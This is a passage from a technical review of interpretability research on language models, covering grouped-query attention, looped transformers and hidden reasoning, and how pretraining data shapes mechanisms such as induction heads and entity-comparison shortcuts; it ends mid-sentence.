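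The diffusion models also spread the computation more evenly across components. In Qwen and Llama, a few components pushed the output strongly towards particular names or digits, whereas the corresponding components in Dream and DiffuLLaMA had weaker, more general effects.

The conversion changed the training objective, the training data and the way the model produces text, so Kong and colleagues attribute the differences to the whole process. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen trained on the same extra data but still writing from left to right. Without it, we can't tell how many of the Countdown edges would have changed from the extra training data alone.

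### Shared keys and values

The largest reported effect of attention design comes from a comparison with much less control. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. If Q, K and V are the matrices that hold them for all the tokens, and d is the length of a key, head i computes:

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

Softmax is the step that converts scores into weights. In grouped-query attention, r query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs:

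headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i / r⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Heads 0 to 5 use the first set of keys and values, and heads 6 to 11 use the second.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to damage performance on a task by 80%. He tested factual recall both on questions that every model in the family could answer and on questions that the particular model could answer.

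| Model | Names | Induction | Facts known to the family | Facts known to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-1.4B uses 22 heads for induction and 50 for the shared facts, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is similar in size, uses 6 and 1. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which would make many current models easier to interpret than their size suggests.

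Grouped-query attention may not be the cause of the different counts in Pythia and Qwen2.5, because the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. He also gave them the factual questions in different formats. He says that identifying the cause would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

Counting key-value heads may also favour Qwen, because ablating one affects every query head that shares it. If the six ablations for induction in Qwen2.5-1.5B each removed a different key-value head, they disrupted 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. A fairer test would ablate Pythia's heads in groups of six.

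A further difficulty is that Qwen's critical head is in layer 0, the first layer, for both names and facts in the 1.5B and 7B models. Every later layer builds on what layer 0 adds to the residual stream, so ablating a head there may damage everything the model does rather than one circuit. Lee and colleagues found something similar in their own models, where removing the first block reduced recall by up to 90%. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer of Qwen does no harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage from ablating the layer-0 head. Ruling that out would require measuring how well the model still predicts unrelated text without that head.

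Some of the results are also inconsistent. Venkatesh's table and one sentence of his text give one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but another sentence gives eight. He describes a sudden change between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, from a circuit with some backup to a single bottleneck. If one is the correct number, the count doesn't change, and the evidence for a transition is that the critical head moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Pythia's circuits aren't always diffuse. The 6.9B model needed 93 ablations on one set of facts and only 4 on the other, so the questions used can matter as much as the model.

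*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12, and the paper suggests that they formed together because they read the same compressed vector. However, it compares these heads with published results for other models, not with a matched model that has ordinary attention.

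### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A dense model, unlike a mixture of experts, uses all its weights on every token. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compared the two designs with equivalent numbers of parameters, both in total and in use at one time. The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition, which occurs when a model packs more features into a vector than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Their individual experts also represented features more cleanly. This difference in how models store information could make a mixture-of-experts model easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model follows different steps to an answer.

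For released models, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tried to separate the influence of architecture from that of size and training. Their test is a game with four buttons. One of them shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The model presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the biased one. Across 19 open models, the researchers measured how much of the variation in success each factor could account for, using R², which runs from 0 for none to 1 for all of it:

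| Factors in the regression | R² for success |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.088 |
| Dense or mixture of experts | 0.416 |
| Training regime | 0.862 |
| Training regime and architecture | 0.906 |
| All three | 0.908 |

Architecture adds only 0.044 to R² once the regression includes the training regime, although it looks important when considered alone. The two factors overlap, so much of architecture's apparent effect may come from training. Architecture contributes more to one of the finer measures of behaviour, how consistently a model names the button that the evidence favours, where it raises R² from 0.589 to 0.756.

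The effect of training regime is also hard to isolate. Guiomar and colleagues sorted the models into three groups: reasoning models that could think at length, models that wrote up to 500 tokens of working, and models restricted to a single token. The 0.862 therefore reflects how much a model could write during the test as well as how its developer trained it. With only 19 models, a few unusual ones could also shift these values considerably.

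Even a clean regression of this kind would predict behaviour rather than mechanism.

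## What happens inside a model that runs the same layers repeatedly?

An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once for every token it writes. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, runs a block of layers several times on the same state before it writes anything. It can therefore compute for longer without storing more weights or writing more tokens. If h⁽⁰⁾ stands for the vectors that enter the block and f for the whole block, the update rule is:

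h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

R is the number of times the model runs the same block of layers. With a 4-layer block and R = 8, the model does as many layer computations as an ordinary 32-layer model, so its effective depth is 32, but it stores weights for only 4 layers.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". As with the Dallas question, an ordinary transformer may identify the performer, John Lennon, only after the layers that store his marriage to Yoko Ono. A looped model runs those layers again in the next loop, this time with Lennon already in the state.

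Ouro, a looped language model with up to 2.6 billion parameters, runs its whole stack of layers four times. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, runs one block of layers 32 times, with ordinary layers before and after that block. It also feeds the original input back in at every loop, which is called input injection.

### Fixed points and cycles

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four models: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae, and a version of Llama to which other researchers had added loops after pretraining. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last loop. The distance quickly became small in three of the models, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

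A fixed point is a state that the block leaves unchanged, f(h) = h. The layers inside the block can still change the state, as long as their changes cancel out over a full loop. Suppose the state is a single number, and the block has a first layer that halves it and a second that adds 3. Starting from 0, the values after the second layer are 3, 4.5, 5.25, approaching 6, while the values after the first layer approach 3. The state therefore settles into a cycle that alternates between 3 and 6. Blayney and colleagues found the same kind of cycle, in many more dimensions, in the three models that settled. Attention settles too, because the same weights applied to nearly the same vectors give nearly the same attention pattern.

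They then asked whether a loop resembles a full pass through an ordinary model. Ordinary transformers go through recognisable stages, and one way to track them is to measure how widely each layer spreads its attention. For token i, with attention weights αᵢⱼ on the tokens up to i, the measure is:

mixing = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ / log i

It is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. For the fourth token, weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0 give 0.5.

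In each loop, the mixing scores across Ouro's layers followed much the same sequence as in an ordinary Llama model, although its developers had trained it with loops from the start. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with a single pass. The looped Llama kept the stages of the model it came from, which is less surprising because it inherited that model's weights. Huginn matched no known ordinary model, which the researchers attribute to its rescaling of the residual stream at every layer.

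These similarities are broad. A mixing score measures how widely attention spreads, but not what it retrieves, so one loop could find Lennon and the next Ono with identical scores. Reaching a fixed point doesn't show that a model is reasoning, because Blayney and colleagues found that many untrained, randomly initialised networks with input injection also reach one. Once a model has reached a fixed point, further loops can't add another step to its answer. The researchers say it is unclear whether this helps or restricts reasoning.

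### What stability does

To study why some models settle, they write one loop as:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + nonlinear part

Here xₜ is the state, e is the original input, and A determines how much of the old state carries over. If A's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1, the influence of the old state fades, at least when we ignore the nonlinear part. In three models with loops added after pretraining, the spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52.

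Ouro and Huginn differ in many ways besides stability, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number ρ replaced A. For example, if B e is 3 and there is no nonlinear part, the state settles at 4 when ρ = 0.25 but grows by 3 in every loop when ρ = 1.

They trained these models with a varying number of loops, 8 on average and at most 16, then ran them for up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the model kept the same stages and predicted text about equally well at every depth. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. This is good evidence that stability lets a model keep working beyond the number of loops used in training. The test measured text prediction in one small model, so it doesn't show that the extra loops improve reasoning.

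Forcing a state to settle can even make a network perform worse. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studied looped networks that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles. The states of these networks often oscillate. Removing the oscillation from one network near a solution made its state settle sooner without changing the answer. Removing it earlier, before the output had stabilised, made the network perform worse, which suggests that the oscillation was part of the computation at that stage.

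### Does every loop do the same thing?

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with known intermediate steps, because natural text doesn't show what a model's intermediate states should be. The model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and has to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. In one example, four hops from node 3 lead through nodes 11, 6 and 2 to node 9.

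The researchers compared a block of 4 layers looped 8 times with an ordinary 32-layer model, which does the same amount of computation but has eight times as many parameters. They trained each model from five random seeds and counted the runs that solved the task at every length up to 15 hops.

| Training | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
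| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, with extra training signals at three middle layers | not tested | 2 of 5 |

The ordinary model can represent a solution, but it learns one under a narrower range of conditions than the looped models do. On a 32-node cycle, the ordinary model never solved more than one hop. One of the three looped models solved the first six hops, and the other two did no better than the ordinary model.

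The successful models also differed internally. Using probes, the researchers could read the nodes of the walk one after another as the looped model went through its loops, a pattern they call a staircase. They trained the ordinary model at the lower rate so that it could solve the task. On a four-hop question, no node after the start was readable in its first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. The ordinary model also formed a staircase when it was given extra training signals in its middle layers, so the pattern doesn't require looping.

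On eight-hop questions, models with 8 or 16 loops mostly made about one hop per loop, while models with 4 loops made several per loop. One 16-loop model reached the right answer even though six of the seven intermediate nodes never became readable.

To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues replaced them with states from a run that began at a different node of the same cycle. The model then gave the other run's answer, and always did so when the replacement came late enough. This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but the state may hold more than the current node. In a stricter test, they copied the state from a prompt with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the cycle in its own prompt, but only one of five models did.

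Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that even a single model can vary how many steps it completes per loop. They trained a model with eight loops to walk eight nodes along a graph and decoded its state after each loop. On one walk it advanced mostly one node per loop, and on another mostly two. The weights were the same, so the difference had to come from the state that entered each loop.

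They tested this by learning a linear map J and applying it to the state before one extra loop:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(J(h⁽ʳ⁾))

The block's own weights were unchanged. J is a map that acts on each token separately, so it can't follow a link in the graph by itself. With one version of J, a model that had finished its walk moved one node further in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2% without it. Another version moved the model two nodes further in 98.2% of cases. Both versions became less reliable with repetition, and by the third extra loop they reached the right node in only 56.3% and 23.6% of cases.

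Part of the effect came from changes in attention. Copying only the attention patterns from runs with the one-node map into runs without it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. In Ouro-2.6B, which Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned on questions about passing letters between people, a similar copy raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256.

The model applies the same function in every loop, but that function can carry out different steps depending on the state. This is compatible with the cycles that Blayney and colleagues found, since a layer can have a similar attention pattern in every loop and still retrieve a different node. But J is an added component, so the experiment shows which steps the block can perform, not what determines which step an unmodified model performs.

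### Do the loops contain a hidden chain of thought?

A looped model would have something like a hidden chain of thought if its state held intermediate results in order and later loops used them. The permutation models come close to meeting these conditions, but their task has an obvious right answer at every step. To study language models, researchers have mostly used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an intermediate state to see which token ranks highest.

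Kohli and colleagues used it on small transformers trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training questions combined only 95% of these facts, and the hardest test combined the other 5%. An ordinary 8-layer model never passed this test. A 4-layer block looped twice, which uses the same amount of computation, learned to answer such questions, though long after it had memorised the training set. On familiar facts, the bridge entity (the equivalent of John Lennon) became readable when the looped model began to answer new questions.

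The logit lens has the same weakness as a probe, though. The bridge entity was often readable in the ordinary model too, on questions that model got wrong.

More loops also allowed longer chains. After training on questions of up to 12 hops, a model trained with 6 loops could answer questions of up to 14 hops when it ran extra loops, and one trained with 8 loops could answer questions of up to 19. Running too many loops made the correct answer less certain again, an effect called overthinking.

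Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a looped model on a very similar task, but its internal reasoning was harder to read. The model needed one loop for one-hop questions and typically four for ten-hop questions, which suggests that it was working through steps. Yet the logit lens never revealed an intermediate entity, and the correct answer overtook the other candidates within a single loop. These results come from one model trained from one random seed.

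Results on large models have been no clearer. Sesodia and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found little sign of a step-by-step chain in Huginn, and suggest that the method may be partly responsible. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, probes detected every hop of a four-hop walk in most runs, but the logit lens detected every hop in only one run for each number of loops. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, which may have made it less likely to assign a fixed step to each loop.

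Coconut and CODI also hide intermediate steps, but without looping over depth. They feed the last layer's vector back as the next input, called a latent token, instead of converting it into a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained such models to produce six latent tokens before answering. On two logic datasets, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent tokens.

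Coconut still looked much better than a model that answered immediately, scoring 98% against 76% on one of the logic datasets when both were built on GPT-2 Small. But Coconut had also learned from worked solutions. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models on the same data to answer either immediately or after hidden steps, Coconut's advantage disappeared, which showed that it had come from the training rather than the hidden steps.

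The latent tokens did matter on arithmetic problems. The researchers looked for the numbers of a correct worked solution among the ten words or numbers that each latent token most strongly suggested. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time. In these searches, the researchers could also fill in numbers from the question itself. When they did not, the percentages for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because the latent tokens held results such as 30 but not the 10 and 3 that produced it.

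Dilgren and Wiegreffe call this evidence correlational, and training on worked solutions may have made the steps unusually easy to read. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers should treat latent thoughts as hidden states of a computation, not as explanations, until controls and interventions support a stronger claim. By that standard, there is good evidence of hidden intermediate steps in some small models on artificial tasks, but not of a general hidden chain of thought in large looped models.

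### Is it the looping that helps?

Looping saves parameters but not computation. *SMELT* (2026) points out that most studies compare a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same number of parameters and so uses less computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Ouro-2.6B, which runs its layers four times, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports that when both use the same amount of computation, looped models trained from scratch usually predict text less well than ordinary ones but still do well on reasoning tasks.

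The effect of looping depends heavily on where the extra computation goes. *SMELT* reports that looping only the middle layers gives better text prediction than looping the whole stack. In the permutation experiment, a 4-layer block looped 8 times always succeeded at the higher learning rate, while a 16-layer block with the same effective depth, looped twice, never did. Adding a fixed number of loops to Qwen3 base models after pretraining did worse than using the same computation in other ways, but letting the number of loops vary helped.

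Gao and colleagues changed only the order of the layers. Their 6-billion-parameter model runs each layer twice before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) instead of repeating the whole stack (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). It overtook the stack-repeating version after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. This order can't return a late layer's result to an early layer, which is what helps with the Imagine question, so the improvement must have another cause.

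Recursion alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, but sharing weights has its own effect. Kohli and colleagues' 8-layer control used as much computation as the looped model and still failed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that sharing weights is not the best use of computation when training text is plentiful. When the model had to train on the same text repeatedly, looping did at least as well as adding the same depth with separate weights, probably because shared weights limit how much a model can memorise.

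### What the length of written reasoning leaves out

The number of tokens in a looped model's chain of thought is a poor guide to how much computation the model did. If two models have the same looped block, but one runs it 4 times per token and the other 32 times, 100 tokens take 400 runs of the block in the first model and 3,200 in the second.

Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that loops can replace written steps in general. They construct a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each loop performs one step of the simulation, and the model writes a token only after its last loop:

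written tokens ≈ simulated steps / loops per token

If each loop performs one step of a simulation, 1,200 steps take 1,200 tokens at one loop per token, or 100 tokens at twelve loops per token. The computation is the same, but a reader of the shorter version sees only every twelfth state. Adding loops doesn't increase the number of learned weights.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that training would produce one. Zhou and Lu chose the weights by hand and assumed the model's memory already held the input in the right arrangement. They present the implications for real language models as untested conjectures. They also suspect that training would struggle to find such weights when each token covers many steps, because training on next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the steps in between.

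Trained models have replaced written steps with silent computation on a small scale. The permutation models follow up to eight dependent hops before they write a node number, and Kohli and colleagues trained models that answer questions about much longer chains of invented facts without writing any steps. At a larger scale, Ouro-2.6B used four loops to correctly answer 251 of 256 questions about eight letter transfers. It needed fine-tuning and a learned map to steer its state, and without the map it answered none correctly. None of these experiments shows a large looped model spontaneously replacing a long written argument with silent computation.

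The number of loops shows how much computation went into each token. If the model determines when to stop, the number can also indicate how difficult a question is. Kohli and colleagues let their model stop once its prediction was both stable and confident, and it used more loops on questions with more hops. But the count doesn't show what the model computed. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* warns that unreliable tools for reading hidden states could lead auditors to monitor the wrong features and miss the computation behind harmful behaviour.

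## How does training data determine which mechanisms form?

A mechanism is likely to form in pretraining only if it helps the model predict the next token, and whether it helps depends on the text. If every document that mentioned Dallas also mentioned Austin, a model could learn to predict "Austin" directly from "Dallas" and would gain little from identifying Texas as the state. As with architecture, the clearest evidence comes from small models trained under matched conditions.

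### Data that make the prompt worth using

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which training data produce this ability in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They gave small transformers sequences of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one more character to label. A model could memorise the label for each kind of character, or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

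The models learned to copy labels from the sequence when the data contained many rare classes and were bursty, meaning that a character appeared several times in one sequence and then not again for a long time. A model has few chances to memorise the label of a rare class, and burstiness makes it likely that the label is already in the sequence. When there were few classes, spread evenly over the sequences, the models memorised the labels instead. Natural text has both properties, since a surname may appear many times in one news article and not at all in the next thousand. Recurrent networks trained on the same kind of data didn't learn in context, so the architecture mattered too.

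Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, propose a more general cause. They argue that hierarchical structure in the data explains the induction heads described earlier and two other things that researchers have found inside many language models:

- Function vectors are vectors that some attention heads compute from the examples in a prompt. Adding one to the activations on a different prompt makes the model do the task without the examples.
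- The Hydra effect occurs when a researcher ablates one component and later components compensate for the loss.

Their artificial sequences resemble articles made up of paragraphs. The generator picks a hidden topic for each article, then a hidden subtopic for each paragraph that depends on the topic. Most tokens in a paragraph depend only on its subtopic, but the last one depends on both:

P(last token) ∝ α E₀(token, topic) + (1 − α) E₁(token, subtopic)

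E₀ and E₁ are fixed tables of preferences, and α sets their relative weight. A model has to infer the topic from the other paragraphs to predict the last token well. In a "flat" control version, the last token depends only on the subtopic, so the other paragraphs don't help predict it. The two versions have the same surface statistics.

The theory behind the experiment is that evidence about the topic adds up across paragraphs:

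log P(topic | text) = log P(topic) + Σᵢ eᵢ − log P(text)

Here eᵢ is the evidence from paragraph i. If two topics are equally likely at first and each of two paragraphs favours topic A by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 9 to 1. Separate components can handle the two paragraphs, so if a researcher removes one component, the evidence from the other still favours A by 3 to 1. This redundancy is the paper's explanation of the Hydra effect, although the full argument also needs assumptions about how the model combines the evidence.

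Transformers trained on the hierarchical data developed induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect, in which other parts of the model compensate for an ablated component. The scores of those trained on the flat data stayed near zero. The compensation was clear when the researchers ablated single attention heads, but not when they ablated whole layers. They also trained larger models on two kinds of artificial text, one generated by a grammar with nested structure and one in which each token depended only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The model trained on the nested text developed induction heads after about 6,000 training steps, its function vectors became much stronger at about the same time, and it showed the Hydra effect. The other model developed none of these.

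This is good evidence that a single change to the data can produce all three phenomena, but weaker evidence that hierarchy is the property responsible. Removing the article's topic also meant that the other paragraphs no longer helped with prediction, and data can make earlier text useful without a hierarchy of topics, as the bursty labels of Chan, Santoro and colleagues did. The grammar text differs from its control in other ways too. For example, each document has its own set of frequent words, which makes earlier text useful for predicting later text. Rohweder and colleagues call hierarchy an absolute necessity, but to show this they would need a control in which earlier text is useful and there is no hierarchy. Their results fit just as well with the more modest explanation that these mechanisms form when distant text helps to predict the next token.

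### Comparing countries without comparing their size

A model can also answer a question with a shortcut that the training data happen to support. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the 2022 experiments) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, with an area of 8.51 million square kilometres to France's 552,000 or so, but a large public training corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that picks the country mentioned more often will wrongly answer France, and so will a model that always picks the country named first.

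Familiarity is a reasonable guide to a country's size, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. The correlation between area and mentions is 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Mentions roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. China appears 441 million times in the corpus and Luxembourg 6.8 million times.

The researchers trained transformers with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of natural text, which each model read twice. These models were too small to learn the comparison from natural text alone, so the researchers mixed in sentences that compared two countries and gave the right answer. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicts the model's choice between countries 1 and 2:

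P(model picks country 1) = σ(b + w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(v₁/v₂))

Here n is the number of times the model has seen each country's name so far, and v is the country's true area. They tested every pair in both orders, so the constant b captures any preference for the country named first or last. To measure how much a strategy matters, they removed its term and recorded how much the regression's accuracy in predicting the model's choices fell. If the regression predicts 90% of the choices with all three terms and 72% without area, area scores 18 percentage points.

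The amount of comparison data affected the later strategies but not the first one:

| Share of comparison sentences | Frequency | Position | True area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | from then to the end | never |
| 0.01% | the same | from then to the end | never |
| 0.1% | the same | for a shorter period | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

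With 0.1% comparison data, the model started to use the right criterion after training on about 650 million tokens. With 1%, it switched directly from frequency to area. Chan and colleagues conclude that the model learns the task only above a critical density of relevant data. But the total amount of comparison data could also explain this. The 0.01% model was trained on about 200,000 tokens of comparisons in total, while the 0.1% model had been trained on about 650,000 by the time it switched. The 0.01% model might have switched too with more training.

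The researchers then kept the share at 0.1% and made countries appear about equally often in the natural text, in the comparison sentences, or in both. Equal mentions in the natural text greatly weakened the frequency phase. Equal mentions in both almost removed it, and the model learned to use area earliest and most strongly in this case. For comparisons of people's birth years, the distribution in the comparison sentences mattered more, perhaps because people appear less often than countries in natural text.

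This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed the data and retrained the model. But to equalise the mentions they had to choose different passages, with less about United States politics and more about small countries, so the subject matter changed as well. The models trained on uneven data also never fully lost the frequency shortcut. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar country.

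#### The same order in larger models

OLMo-2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released their training text and checkpoints. Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to four of them, without adding any comparison data:

| Model | Accuracy at first checkpoint | Accuracy at last checkpoint | Area takes over after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 59.8% | 60.9% | never |
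| 7B | 65.1% | 64.7% | never |
| 13B | 66.7% | 74.4% | about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 56.4% | 84.5% | about 400 billion tokens |

All four models shifted from relying on frequency to relying on position, and the two largest then shifted to area. The 7B model's accuracy was almost the same at the start and the end, so accuracy alone would not have revealed its shift from frequency to position.

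Testing each pair in both orders makes the position phase easy to see. After 84 billion tokens, the 32B model picked whichever person came second in 72.5% of the birth-year pairs. By the end of this stage of training, it picked the right country in both orders for 78.1% of the area pairs. Across nine comparison tasks, each asked in both directions (such as larger and smaller), frequency was the most important factor at the first checkpoint in 15 of 18 cases. Those 15 included eight of the nine questions about which entity was smaller, older or otherwise lower. The more familiar answer to those questions is usually wrong, so the model was not just showing early signs of knowing the facts.

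Some tasks skipped a phase, and the 32B model didn't master all of them. The experiment on OLMo-2 also doesn't show that uneven mentions caused the phases in the larger models, because nobody retrained those models on different text.

The phases describe a model's choices, not its computation. The researchers checked that the small model hadn't memorised pairs. When they left 20% of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences, area predicted the model's choices on those pairs about as well as on the others. But every country appeared in many other comparisons, so the model could have learned a ranking without storing any areas. Researchers would have to examine the activations to distinguish a stored ranking from stored areas, or to find the components that produce the position shortcut.

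### Tracing an answer back to documents

Where retraining is too expensive, influence functions offer an estimate instead. They ask how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. For a document z and an answer q, the estimate is:

influence = ∇log P(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

The gradient ∇log P(q) is the direction of weight change that increases the answer's probability fastest, and ∇log P(z) is the same for the document. If they point in similar directions, learning the document also makes the answer more probable. H describes how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in each direction, so dividing by it reduces the effect of changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

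In a model with two weights, the answer's gradient might be (2, 1), and the loss might curve four times as sharply along the second weight as along the first, giving H the values 1 and 4. A document with gradient (3, 0) would then have an influence of 2 × 3 / 1 = 6, while a document with the larger gradient (0, 8) would have an influence of only 1 × 8 / 4 = 2. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

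Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how strongly 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining documents influenced the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For the mathematical problems, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. Many of them demonstrated a procedure, for instance with a formula or code. A document that was influential for one slope problem also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned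 a general method from many demonstrations, and it would be hard to explain if they were retrieving memorised solutions.

The estimate has several limits. It assumes a small change near the model's final weights, but the training run was long and each document affected how the model learned from later ones. The 2.5 billion tokens were a small sample of the pretraining text, so a more influential document could have been outside it. A page of equations may raise the probability of a worked solution partly by making mathematical notation more likely. Finally, a document's influence on an answer is evidence about what the models learned from, but it doesn't identify the components that produce the answer.

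The choice of checkpoint also matters. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a related method to rank text by its influence on particular attention heads instead of on answers. These heads help a model match the current token with an earlier one, which is part of what induction heads do. They ranked the text once while the matching ability was forming and again about 1.5 billion tokens later. The two selections shared fewer than half of their passages. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the earlier selection predicted text better in all six subject areas tested, though they ran each version only once. So the documents that appear most influential in a finished model may not be those that most helped build the mechanism.

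### How many worked examples should pretraining contain?

If models learn procedures from demonstrations, developers might want to fill pretraining data with worked solutions, but these take up space that could go to individual facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using an artificial world with 64 entities and 8 relations. Each relation leads from each entity to another, which gives 512 facts. A problem names a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model has to work out which entity they lead to.

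The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in worked solutions that listed each step. The researchers then tested it on problems that needed at least one fact it had never seen in a worked solution. Training minimised a mixture of two losses:

loss = β × loss on single facts + (1 − β) × average loss per step on worked solutions

A small one-layer transformer did best when trained on a mixture of single facts and worked solutions, because it didn't learn to carry out several steps from single facts alone, while the worked solutions didn't cover all the facts. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which a small transformer had learned a fact but couldn't use it as the second step of a question.

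The best share of single facts in the training data generally rose as the problems got longer, possibly because longer worked solutions use up more of a fixed training budget. It also tended to be higher when the worked solutions covered more of the facts, which is harder to explain intuitively. There were exceptions when 30% of the facts were missing from the solutions, although several mixtures did almost equally well in those cases. Huang and colleagues derived the same two trends mathematically for a simpler model. They also report that the best mixture depends on problem difficulty and coverage when the training text is natural language.

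These experiments measured accuracy, so they show that the mixture affects whether a model can combine facts, but they don't show how the model combines them. The architecture also limits how much worked solutions can help. The Mamba model that Pengmei and colleagues trained on written steps still failed on unfamiliar entities.

Reasoning data in pretraining also complicate comparisons between base models and reasoning models. Huang and colleagues point out that the developers of Olmo 3 included long written reasoning in mid-training, and that the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Nano included examples of the kind used in supervised fine-tuning. The base versions of such models have already learned from reasoning data, so a mechanism found in both the base model and its post-trained version may still have come from that data.

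### Does the order of the data matter?

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 100 billion tokens in different orders. For one version, they moved 1.2 billion tokens of selected passages to the beginning of training. Their ranking had linked these passages to matching tokens and retrieving what followed. This version learned to match tokens sooner, and after 82 billion tokens it predicted text better than the other version did after 100 billion. The advantage lasted to the end of training, but they completed only one full training run of each version.

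A separate experiment used a 350-million-parameter model to test three kinds of data in sequence. The model was first trained on 3 billion tokens of ordinary text, with the passages for matching and retrieval at the start, and then on a set of facts. Finally, it was trained to choose between relying on a passage and relying on what it had already learned. For example, a passage might give the year of Isaac Newton's death as 1790, when he actually died in 1727. The right answer is 1790 if the instruction is to follow the passage, and 1727 if it is to use established knowledge.

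The test covered 640 facts that the model had learned in the second stage but not practised on in the third. To succeed on a pair of questions, the model had to prefer the right answer under both instructions:

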